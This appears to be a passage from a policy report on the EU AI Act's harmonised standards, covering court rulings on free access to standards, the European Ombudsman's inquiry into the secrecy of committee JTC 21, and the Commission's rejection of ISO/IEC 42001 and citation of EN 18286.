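In 2018, Public.Resource.Org, a Californian non-profit that puts laws and standards online, and Right to Know, an Irish group that campaigns for open government, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards. Three set safety rules for toys, including chemistry sets, and one described a test for nickel. All four were on sale, but the two groups argued that nobody should have to pay to read the law.

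They relied on the EU's regulation on access to documents, which lets people request documents that an institution holds. The institution may refuse if disclosure would harm somebody's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission refused on commercial grounds, and in 2021 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the refusal. The court accepted that copyright protected the standards and that free copies would hurt sales. It gave more weight to the public interest in a working standards system than to free access.

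The Court of Justice reversed this on 5 March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*. Following *James Elliott*, it reasoned that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, the rule of law requires that people can find out what is in them. It also noted that anyone who wants to overcome a product's presumption of conformity has to show either that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard is deficient. A parent worried about a chemistry set can do neither without reading the standard. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure and annulled the Commission's refusal.

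As Verfassungsblog (2024) pointed out, the judgment left unclear whether the EU must publish standards in full or only supply them on request, and whether they remain under copyright.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took the principle further in April 2026, in a Dutch case about cigarettes. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and refers to ISO standards for the measurements. An anti-smoking foundation believed that filter cigarettes exceeded the limits. The Court held that the foundation must be able to consult the ISO methods, and that access must be general, effective, free of charge and non-discriminatory.

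The foundation gained less from this than it had hoped. According to the Dutch public health institute, almost every filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands might exceed the limits under a more demanding test. But Courthouse News' *Cigarette showdown at EU court ends with a twist* reports that the Court barred judges from replacing the ISO method. The case differs from *James Elliott* because the tobacco directive itself prescribes the method. The AI Act mostly leaves companies free to comply without following a standard, so a court would have less reason to treat a test in an AI standard as the only valid one.

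### What the judges can and cannot examine

Together, the rulings open both the final text of a cited standard and the Commission's decision to cite it to judicial review. The Court can interpret the text, and people can demand to see it. The EU's courts can also annul the decision if it is unlawful, because it is an act of an EU institution.

The regulation on access covers documents that EU institutions hold, so it does not cover drafts, minutes and lists of experts held only by CEN and CENELEC, which are not EU institutions. The Commission receives some drafts, and anyone may ask it for them. However, the Court based the public interest in disclosure on the legal effects of a cited standard, and a draft has no such effects. Complaints about secrecy in the drafting of AI standards have gone to the European Ombudsman instead.

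Published standards don't show how the text changed during drafting, which makes it hard to find out why a standard is weak. Suppose an early draft limited a hiring system's error rate for disabled applicants, and the limit was removed after a company objected. The published text would not show that the limit had existed or who had wanted it removed.

The rulings also don't provide a way to sue CEN or CENELEC in the EU's courts. An action for annulment can be brought only against the EU's own institutions and bodies, and in *James Elliott* the Court of Justice treated CEN as a private organisation outside that group. Claimants have more scope in national courts. In *Fra.bo v DVGW* (2012), the Court let an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings invoke the free movement of goods against a private German standards and certification body, because German law treated products with its certificate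 as compliant. That helps companies that a standard shuts out of the market, but it is of little use to people whom a lax standard fails to protect. None of these rulings decided whether such people could claim damages from the drafters. Companies may also be able to use competition law, which American plaintiffs have used successfully against a standards body.

### Who could challenge an AI standard

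If the Commission cited the standard with no error limit, a charity for disabled people would have two months to ask the General Court to annul the citation, but it would first have to prove standing, meaning a right to bring the case.

Private claimants normally have to show that a decision concerns them directly and individually. Individual concern is harder to show, because the decision must affect them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. The EU treaties drop that condition for some measures of general application, and a citation might qualify. The charity would still need to show direct concern, and the Commission could reply that the citation changes the legal position of developers but not that of job applicants.

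Associations have three further ways to gain standing, according to Mondaq's *EU General Court Bars Patient Association From Challenging Medicine Authorisation Refusal*. A law may give them procedural rights, their members may have standing, or the decision may affect the association's own position, for example as a negotiator. An Italian association of mothers of children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy met none of these conditions when it challenged the Commission's refusal to renew a drug's authorisation. The mothers founded it only a day after the refusal, so an established group might do better. ANEC and ETUC, which the EU pays to represent consumers and workers in standards work, could perhaps argue that EU law gives them procedural rights, but those rights concern the drafting of standards more than their citation.

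Companies can establish standing more easily. In June 2026 the aircraft maker Dassault persuaded the General Court to annul technical criteria that had excluded business jets from the EU's list of climate-friendly investments. The Commission had written those criteria itself, so the case did not concern harmonised standards. But Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Rules on Taxonomy Criteria* notes that the criteria's effect on reporting and financing was enough to give Dassault standing. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a standard that raised its costs. Judicial review may therefore put more pressure on the Commission to avoid strict standards than to avoid weak ones.

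Member states and the European Parliament do not have to prove standing. Germany, for example, challenged the Commission's decisions on several construction standards that it considered inadequate, but it lost. Persuading a government to sue may be more realistic for the charity than suing alone.

A standard can also be challenged through a national court. A rejected job applicant could sue the employer or the developer, who might rely on the presumption of conformity. The applicant would then argue that the standard is deficient and that the Commission should never have cited it. A national judge cannot annul the citation but can ask the Court of Justice whether it is valid. Standing is much less of a problem on this route, since the applicant has suffered the harm. But the applicant would have to find out that an AI system caused the rejection, pay for the case and wait for the answer.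 Elliott sued in 2008 and the Court of Justice ruled in 2016, so an AI standard might be out of date by the time the Court considered it.

### Copyright and the cost of free access

CEN and CENELEC have defended their copyright throughout. On the day of the 2024 ruling, their *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) welcomed the Court's decision not to follow its Advocate General, an adviser who had proposed to deny harmonised standards copyright altogether. They distinguish reading a standard from reproducing it. CEN and CENELEC (2025) supported free reading access as long as their intellectual property stayed protected, and national standards bodies have set up online platforms for this. CEN and CENELEC (2026) said the cigarette ruling confirmed this approach, since the Court had again said nothing against copyright.

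National standards bodies sell standards to pay for the system that produces them. Lawyers for the two non-profits predicted that the 2024 ruling would end those sales and "require a full reset of the European Standardisation System", according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024).

Standards bodies can fund their work without selling standards. ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, puts its texts online for free. CircleID's *Recent Advancements in the Rights to Public Knowledge*, an opinion piece hostile to paywalls, says that most technical standards organisations now do the same and are funded by their participants. This answers the claim that free standards are unaffordable, but the participants with the most money are companies. If a standards body raised its membership fees to replace lost sales income, small charities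 would find it harder to join and help write the standards.

Public money would avoid that problem. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* explains that, in the cigarette case, the Court said the EU must bear the cost of free access to standards that its legislation makes compulsory. The loss may also be smaller than the lawyers' prediction suggests. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards are harmonised, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian newspaper report. If only those became free, the standards bodies could still sell more than 85 per cent of their catalogue, though the harmonised standards may well be among the best sellers.

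The Commission now supports free access to standards. The head of its standards policy unit said at a hearing that under the rulings, standards should be "public, free, and accessible" (EESC, 2026). The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation would write this into law, with dedicated online repositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

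After the 2024 ruling, the Commission also granted requests for some of ISO and IEC's international standards. In December 2024, the two organisations asked the General Court to annul that decision. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) lists three complaints: the Commission did not consult them, did not assess whether an overriding public interest applied to international standards as opposed to harmonised ones, and ignored possible harm to international relations.

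The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet. The cigarette judgment has weakened the second complaint by requiring free access to ISO standards, at least where EU legislation makes them compulsory. The result will matter for AI because JTC 21 draws heavily on ISO and IEC texts. If ISO and IEC win on the second complaint, people may be able to read a European AI standard for free but still have to pay for an international standard it refers to.

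## The European Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards

Corporate Europe Observatory had identified only some of JTC 21's members, and the court rulings on published standards gave it no right to a list of the rest. In July 2025 the group took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration (poor or improper conduct) by EU institutions. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the European Commission but urged it to press CEN and CENELEC to be more open.

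### The complaint

The group had first sent written questions to the European Commission in December 2024, including whether a process without public minutes or a list of participants allowed enough democratic control. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle of standards work and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct.

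On 12 May 2025 the group used the EU's regulation on access to documents to ask the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of one working group. Institutions normally have 15 working days to answer, but the Commission did not reply until 28 August, after the group had complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July. The Commission said that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

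The European Commission later pointed out that the group never asked it to review this answer. That may have been a missed opportunity, because only an answer given after such a review can be challenged in the EU's General Court. Unlike the Ombudsman, the court could have made a binding ruling on whether the Commission had to release the minutes.

The complaint relied on *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org*. If harmonised standards are part of EU law and the Commission plays a central role in producing them, the group argued, then the Commission must make sure that the process respects the rule of law. It made four demands:

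- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards.
- It should ensure that consultants publicly declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- The minutes and working documents of the committees and working groups should be public.
- The Commission should do more to balance the interests represented in standards work.

As a model, the group proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies.

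### The inquiry

Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter to the Commission's president, published by the European Ombudsman as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The drafters would therefore have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

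The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. Anjinho thought this was difficult to reconcile with recent case law, since the Court of Justice had required "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. She asked the Commission 13 questions about its role, the transparency of the process and the range of people taking part.

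She also asked to inspect documents, including any interim reviews of the drafts, the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members, and the records of its Inclusiveness task group. Her office would not pass confidential material to the complainant without the Commission's agreement.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the deadline. It said the quotation about its responsibility was incomplete, because it had also mentioned its power to review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. It now described its role as central before, during and after the drafting, because it issues the request, monitors the work and assesses the result. After it cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. But it maintained that it may not interfere with the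 technical content if a standard complies with the law and the drafters followed the proper procedure.

Some of the evidence for close monitoring is weaker than it appears. The Commission listed its handbook on European standardisation, the Vademecum, among the improvements it had made after *James Elliott*, but the handbook dates from 2015, before the October 2016 judgment. The Commission also relies on reports from the standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on the AI request, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society, and every year on their work in general. CEN gathered much of the data for its 2025 annual report by surveying its own members, the national standards bodies. Commission officials do attend JTC 21's meetings, so they have some means of checking what they are told.

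The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, was satisfied on several points, and in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) she thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitored the work and tried to include more people. She still saw important unresolved issues about transparency. Her staff would meet Commission officials before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

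### The confidentiality rules

CEN and CENELEC have several rules that keep JTC 21's work private. Under their internal regulations, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. Experts also assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the standards. In January 2025 the Commission cited copyright and personal data protection as the two reasons the public could not have the minutes.

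A narrower rule in the code of conduct covers information from meetings that does not appear in the official minutes. Participants who use such information may not reveal who supplied it, or that person's employer, without consent. Many policy meetings have a similar rule, for good reason. An engineer may be willing to admit that a proposed test would miss a fault in her company's product if nobody can quote her by name. But the rule covers what participants disclose about one another, so it would not stop CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list of the organisations that take part.

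EU law requires some transparency, but much of it benefits other institutions. Standards bodies must send their drafts to one another and to the Commission on request. The public gets a work programme and, late in the process, a chance to comment on the draft. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that, for AI, they had gone beyond their usual practice by adding a website, a LinkedIn group and the Inclusiveness newsletter. These help people follow the committee's progress, but none shows who proposed or opposed a particular requirement.

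### Does the Commission know who the experts are?

The European Commission responded to the demand for the experts' affiliations by saying it did not have them. JTC 21's documents are on an online platform that CEN owns jointly with ISO. The Commission said the platform's member list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

The Commission's statement that it does not receive minutes "directly" may be literally true, but it is a poor defence because its staff may still be able to read them. Five officials from the unit that supervises the AI Act, and a few colleagues elsewhere in the Commission, can open JTC 21's folders on the platform. Whether an institution holds a document that its officials can open on somebody else's platform is a real legal question, and the Commission did not address it.

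The Commission can also ask for information it lacks. For the inquiry, it obtained documents and additional information from the standards bodies, as Anjinho acknowledged in April. It could similarly request the experts' affiliations and publish their employers without their names, which would address most of the concern about personal data. The Commission would need to take some care with self-employed experts, whose business names may identify them.

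The Commission said it did not know who the members of JTC 21 worked for, and this also undermines its other arguments. To persuade the Ombudsman that industry did not dominate the committee, it cited the disputed questionnaire on the experts' backgrounds, but it could not check the answers without a list of employers.

### Can a draft stay secret because it is not yet law?

The Commission had a stronger legal argument for withholding drafts and minutes. In *Public.Resource.Org*, the right to read a standard depended on the legal effects of citation, and the Commission had not yet cited any AI standards when it replied to Anjinho. The Commission concluded that the ruling created no overriding public interest in disclosing the drafts, agendas or minutes, and that it had to refuse access to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

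This is a fair reading of what the Court decided, but as the European Ombudsman observed, the Court took no position on documents from the drafting stage. Someone could still argue that there is a public interest in disclosing them on other grounds, such as the effect of AI standards on fundamental rights. Bills are not law either, yet parliaments publish them so that people can object in time.

The Commission replied that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. By that stage the experts have settled most of the text, and under the faster procedure they may not consider the comments until the next version. Commenters also see the draft without the discussion behind it.

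Disclosing drafts could cause commercial harm, since someone with a late draft may not buy the finished standard. Such harm is much less plausible from disclosing a list of employers or an agenda.

The Commission's reasoning could also keep a standard's drafting history secret permanently. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) records that the Commission has now cited EN 18286, the standard on quality management, so the published text is part of EU law. But the Commission treated minutes and experts' contributions as supporting documents that are not law, and citation does not change their status. The Commission could therefore reject a request for them before citation as too early, and still reject a later request because they are supporting documents.

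### Would rules for expert groups drive out industry?

The European Commission's firmest objection was to Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal to borrow the expert-group rules. The Commission explained that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose expertise it badly needs.

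The objection is partly right, because an engineer whose employer sells hiring software has an interest in how strictly a standard treats it. However, the Commission's 2016 decision on expert groups applies the conflict-of-interest rules to people appointed in a personal capacity. Companies and trade associations can also be members and openly represent their own interests if they sign up to the EU's register of lobbyists. JTC 21 could treat company experts the same way, which would make their interests public without excluding industry.

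The expert-group rules on transparency would not exclude anyone. In an earlier inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that all relevant documents of active expert groups, including agendas and minutes, should be available in a public register. The Commission's only reply on extending this to JTC 21 was that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and it offered no such assessment.

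Some evidence suggests that openness does not deter companies from taking part. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, publishes its drafts, minutes and mailing lists, and many company engineers still participate. It gives its standards away, so it has no sales to lose, and CEN and CENELEC would have more reason to worry about publishing working drafts. The comparison still supports releasing at least the names of organisations and the minutes. Experts might speak less frankly if the minutes attributed remarks to them, but the minutes could record the arguments and the decision without naming the speakers.

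The demand about consultants' clients received no direct answer. Anjinho asked how many members worked for consultancies and what interests the experts represented, but none of her 13 questions specifically concerned consultants' clients, and the Commission did not raise them. The omission is significant because a published list of employers would reveal little about a consultant whose client is an unnamed technology company. Lobbying firms in the EU's register already have to name their clients, which weakens any objection from consultants that their contracts are confidential. A consultant who helps write rules with legal effect has at least as much influence as one who lobbies for them.

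### The decision

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable throughout the process. She also found that it meaningfully reviewed the substance of the resulting standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society participation.

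The Commission had evidence for each of these findings. It had reviewed all the AI drafts in 2025, and its officials attended the meetings. It had repeatedly encouraged national authorities to join JTC 21 and had paid for activities to help civil society and small companies take part. ANEC, the consumer organisation, had set up its own AI task force, and Commission officials attended its first meeting.

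Anjinho nevertheless stressed the importance of transparency in designing measures that will play a key role in applying EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so. Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced the result under a headline about the request for more transparency, without mentioning that the Commission had done nothing wrong. The headline may have given Corporate Europe Observatory more public support than the legal outcome did.

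The two results make sense together if the Commission's legal powers are limited. An institution can hardly commit maladministration by failing to use a power it does not have, and Anjinho had spent the spring asking whether the Commission could require more openness at all. Her use of "encourage" suggests that she saw persuasion as the main option.

The Commission has some leverage. The AI request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report on who takes part, and a future request could ask them to publish that information. They could decline the request, but they would lose work that helps make their standards important. The EU also helps fund the standards bodies and could attach conditions to the money. Refusing to cite a standard would be the strongest form of pressure, but it would probably be unlawful if secrecy were the only complaint, because EU law obliges the Commission to cite standards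 that meet the legal requirements.

### The limits of the Ombudsman's power

The Ombudsman can investigate EU institutions, bodies and agencies. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so only the Commission had to answer in this case. Anjinho therefore had to ask the Commission about the confidentiality rules, and it attached a two-page statement from CEN and CENELEC to its reply. She could not open an inquiry into the two organisations' conduct or judge whether their rules were reasonable.

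This also limited what she could decide. A finding of no maladministration in the Commission's supervision of JTC 21 does not rule out that the committee is badly unbalanced. She also did not have to decide whether the standards would protect people well enough.

However, the Ombudsman had the right to inspect confidential files, so she could see far more than the public or a campaign group searching LinkedIn. This access gives her findings some weight, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence for themselves. If the files showed that one company had dominated a working group, her office could not pass them to the complainant without the Commission's consent.

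The Ombudsman cannot compel anyone to act on her findings or suggestions. If she finds maladministration, the EU treaties give the institution three months to respond, after which she reports to the European Parliament. Her finding in the AI case did not trigger that procedure.

Even a finding of maladministration may achieve little. In November 2025, Euronews reported that the Ombudsman had found maladministration in how the Commission opened laws on sustainability, agriculture and migration to changes after outside lobbying. The following February, the European Coalition for Corporate Justice (2026) and other campaign groups complained that the Commission had admitted failures of transparency but refused to fix them. These groups are not neutral, since they opposed some of the changes, but the Ombudsman could not force the Commission to meet their demands.

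In Bovens's terms, the Ombudsman can still be a forum if publicity or pressure from Parliament follows her judgement. The inquiry also made the Commission give a public explanation, in a 17-page reply, of its officials' role, the grants to civil society and the rules on secrecy. Outsiders had found these details hard to piece together. But the case moved more slowly than the standards. Within four weeks of the opening letter, CEN-CENELEC confirmed that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. By the time Anjinho reached a decision, 14 months after opening the inquiry, the Commission had cited the first AI standard.

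### The proposed Standardisation Regulation

A change in the law could give the Commission powers that the Ombudsman lacks. On 6 October 2026, seven weeks before the decision, the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the one from 2012. It covers all European standards, not only those on AI. Standards bodies would have stronger duties on participation, transparency and accountability, and the public would have free access to standards. The Commission now requests harmonised standards only from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, but the proposal also provides for using other standards organisations.

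The proposal comes closest to meeting Corporate Europe Observatory's demand for balanced representation, since it would strengthen the duty to include civil society. That duty matters most for the national bodies, which vote on the drafts. But it does not pay for participants' time, so a charity that cannot spare an expert for monthly meetings will gain little from an invitation. Groups that do attend may not change the result if they cannot vote.

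Free access would not satisfy the other three demands, because a finished standard does not show who wrote it or what they rejected. A general duty of transparency would help only if it required standards bodies to publish affiliations and minutes and to ask consultants about their clients. Parliament and the member states could still write those requirements into the law. The Commission could then no longer reply that such rules are an internal matter for private organisations, and an ombudsman could much more easily criticise a failure to enforce them.

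CEN and CENELEC would have more reason to listen to the Commission if it could take its requests to other standards organisations. Some of these, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, are also more open. But others might lack the national votes and public enquiry that give outsiders at least some influence over CEN and CENELEC, and an industry consortium could be quicker because fewer people can object. The overall effect would depend largely on whether the same duties applied to every organisation that wrote a standard with legal effect.

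OpenForum Europe, a Brussels organisation that promotes open standards and open-source software, welcomed the proposal the day after its release, as Adach reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). Its support is understandable, since software companies write many of their standards outside the three official European bodies.

BEUC, the European consumer federation, had called for a more basic reform before the Commission made its proposal. Its paper *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) asked the EU to keep some subjects out of standards, including the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights. It also called for laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation, and for a special check by the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board before a new law relied on standards.

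BEUC's demands go further than Corporate Europe Observatory's. BEUC would rather leave moral choices to elected legislators, and JTC 21 would still have to make such choices even if it published every name and all its minutes. Legislators would need far more technical help to make those choices, and might have to amend the law whenever a better test appeared.

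## How the Commission rejected one AI standard and approved another

A European AI standard gains legal effect only if the Commission cites it. Article 17 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures and assigned responsibilities that keep their products in line with the law. The Commission found an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for this purpose. In October 2026 it cited a European standard, EN 18286, instead.

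### The international standard and its committee

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is a standard for managing an organisation's work with AI. The organisation adopts a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks, selects controls to reduce them and regularly checks whether the arrangements work. It can then pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. Both organisations that sell AI and those that only use it can follow the standard.

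ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI, wrote the standard. SC 42 is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. SC 42 answers to JTC 1 and, above all, to the national standards bodies, which can read its drafts, object to them and vote them down. The Commission has no vote and cannot require SC 42 to explain a decision.

The Commission was therefore never a forum for SC 42 in Bovens's sense. Its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 denied the standard a legal effect in Europe, but SC 42 did not have to respond to the Commission, and companies everywhere could keep using the standard.

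The EU usually prefers to reuse international standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that agreements with the international organisations let European bodies adopt such standards in full. Industry had an understandable reason to want that in this case, since a company that sells software on three continents would rather maintain one management system than two. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper by the German industry association Bitkom, asked for the standards to be based on existing industry practices wherever possible, to avoid inconsistencies.

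### Risk to whom?

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard and the Act had different overall objectives and "foundational differences" in their understanding of risk. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by scientists and officials at the Commission, explains the difference over risk. International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

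Suppose a bank builds software to decide who gets a loan. Each year 500 recent immigrants who could repay a loan apply for one, and the software rejects 150 of them, or 30 per cent. It rejects 5 per cent of other creditworthy applicants. At that rate it would have rejected 25 of the immigrants, so the higher rate denies loans to 125 more people. The bank earns about €200 per loan, so it loses about €25,000 a year by rejecting those 125 people. Retraining the software on better data would cost €500,000.

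The bank could pass an audit under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires it to assess how the software affects individuals, so it cannot overlook the 125 people. But the bank sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it accepts any risk that costs less than €100,000 a year, a manager can record the problem, sign it off and look at it again next year. The auditor would mainly check that the bank had followed its own procedure.

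The same software would fail under the Act because the relevant harm is to the 125 people, however little money the bank loses. The bank would have to reduce the risk to them and show by testing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The two tests can also differ the other way. Software that treats every applicant fairly but depends on a supplier close to bankruptcy poses a serious risk to the bank but hardly any to applicants.

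The Commission's objection is sound because ISO/IEC 42001 lets a bank choose whether to make fair treatment one of its objectives, a choice the Act does not allow. A bank that did choose that objective might well fix the software under the standard too.

ISO/IEC 42001 also omits some of what Article 17 requires. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the two item by item and found nothing in the standard on a strategy for complying with the Act, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. The standard has controls for managing data, but organisations choose which to apply. Drafters could have filled these gaps with some extra clauses, and the Joint Research Centre thought a European standard could refer to the useful parts of the international one. The different meaning of risk was harder to fix because it affects the purpose of every procedure.

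The Commission gave its view as guidance to the drafters rather than formally refusing to cite the standard. This saved time, but it probably left companies that disagreed with no decision to challenge in court.

### EN 18286 from draft to citation

JTC 21's working group on operational aspects drafted the replacement. According to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the draft turned Article 17 into specific controls on governance, documentation and evidence, which companies can put in place and auditors can check. As in other standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex to a harmonised standard matches its clauses to the legal provisions they cover, so a reviewer can check the text against the law.

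CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the due date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. National bodies collected comments from the public. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 organisations with partner or liaison status could also comment, including ETUC, ANEC and the equality network Equinet.

The European enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, but DIN, the German standards body, published its version of the draft on 20 February and invited comments until 20 April. By then the European experts were presumably revising the text. A German who commented in April may have had little chance of influencing anything except DIN's own vote.

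The formal vote closed on 11 June, and the standard passed. Neither the vote count nor any national objections appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a large country opposed it. The experts had agreed on the draft unanimously before the enquiry, which suggests that no major dispute remained among them. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reported that ANEC had contributed from the beginning, and presented the result as stronger protection for consumers against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. That is some evidence that consumer representatives had a say, though people who helped write a standard are less independent judges of it than outsiders would be.

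CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October. Companies that follow EN 18286 are now presumed to conform with Article 17, and an authority that doubts their compliance has to disprove it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Article 17, so the duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

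The presumption covers only the management system. EN 18286 can require the bank to have a procedure for dealing with risks to applicants, but the bank also needs to know how to measure the gap between groups and how small it should be. Those questions fall mostly under the separate standards on risk management, data and accuracy.

### The Commission's powers, from first draft to last resort

The Commission starts its review while the experts are still writing, through officials who observe JTC 21's meetings. These officials also sit in the groups that advise on strategy and keep the standards consistent with one another. They have no vote, but experts have good reason to change a clause that the officials say falls short.

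In February 2025, the Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards at once. About a dozen officials from three units and the Joint Research Centre read and commented on them. The three main problems the Commission reported were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. These basic matters were still unsettled six months before the August 2025 deadline. The Commission said the review had shown the experts what was missing and given its own staff practice for the final assessment. Its public account does not show which drafts had which faults, so outsiders cannot check whether the experts corrected them.

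After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission assesses it against the Act, its original request and a checklist. The checklist includes these criteria:

- The requirements should be coherent with EU law.
- The standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably.
- The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and should show compliance objectively.
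- Requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, and not a company's competence or resources.

The Commission agreed these criteria with CEN and CENELEC, so the bodies under review helped to choose the test. The criteria also suit toys better than AI. EN 18286 is a quality management standard, mostly about how a company organises itself, so it can hardly meet the last criterion as written, and the assessors presumably applied that criterion loosely. The ban on interpreting the law is awkward for other AI standards. Experts who state how much bias a hiring system may have are interpreting the Act, but if they leave the figure out, each company will choose its own.

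The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that fails the assessment. Companies may still use the standard, but it gives them no presumption of conformity, which was the main reason for writing it. Refusal is the Commission's most important sanction, though it may never have to refuse a JTC 21 standard, since the possibility gives the experts a reason to listen to the observers.

Member states and the European Parliament can formally object if they think a cited standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. But the Commission decides the outcome, so objectors have to persuade the institution that approved the standard that it made a mistake. Parliament and governments can embarrass the Commission in other ways if it ignores a good argument, but they cannot remove the citation themselves.

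As a last resort, the Commission can write common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. Springlex (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act, lists the circumstances that allow this, including standards that do not adequately address fundamental rights, standards that do not comply with the request, and delays. If a delay is due to technical complexity, the Commission should take that into account before stepping in.

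### Can an adviser judge the result?

Most of the officials who observe JTC 21 work in unit A2 of the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has also named A2 as one of two units with the expertise to assess the finished standards. The officials who tell the experts how to satisfy the Act may therefore later decide whether the standards do so.

These officials are independent of industry in the ways *Who Can Say No?* considers important. Companies do not pay them, and JTC 21 cannot dismiss them. They are less independent of the draft, because an official who told a working group in spring that a clause was good enough would have to admit a mistake to reject it in autumn. A refusal would also cause further delay, and the Commission has been pressing CEN and CENELEC to finish.

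The two known decisions are consistent with this worry. The Commission rejected a text by a committee that it had not been supervising, and approved one by a committee whose meetings its officials had attended for years. But two decisions are very few, and good advice could explain the approval as well as lenient judging could. Officials attend the meetings so that the experts can correct faults early, and if that works, the finished standard should pass.

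The officials' written comments could help distinguish between these explanations. If the comments from February 2025 and the final assessment of EN 18286 were public, readers could see which criticisms the experts accepted and which the Commission dropped. The European Ombudsman found the Commission's review meaningful, which is evidence that it is not a formality.

The Commission used to rely more on outside consultants to assess standards. These consultants were further removed from the drafting, but the Commission says that late rejections and revisions were common under that arrangement. For AI, it chose its own staff to do the assessment because they can raise a problem before the experts spend another year on the text.

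It could keep this advantage by leaving A2 to advise the committee and giving the final assessment to people who had not attended its meetings. The AI Office's other technical unit, A3, or the Joint Research Centre could do this. Both have some prior involvement, since their staff took part in the February review and the Centre had earlier helped to monitor JTC 21. A consultant with no clients in the industry would be the most independent choice, but may be hard to find.

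### Should the Commission write the contested standards itself?

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want to change who leads the drafting because they think better review is not enough. They made their proposal in 2025, after it became clear that JTC 21 would miss its August deadline. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes the proposal.

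Yeung and Shaw accept that the European standards bodies do some jobs well, and would have them continue to write standards whose main purpose is to make products work together or to provide minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over common specifications where the interests of those affected conflict directly with the provider's, or where protecting those interests is politically contested. It would have to consult openly and let a wide range of people take part. Yeung and Shaw regard JTC 21's standards as a good example of work that needs this treatment, because well-resourced companies can shape the standards to suit their commercial interests.

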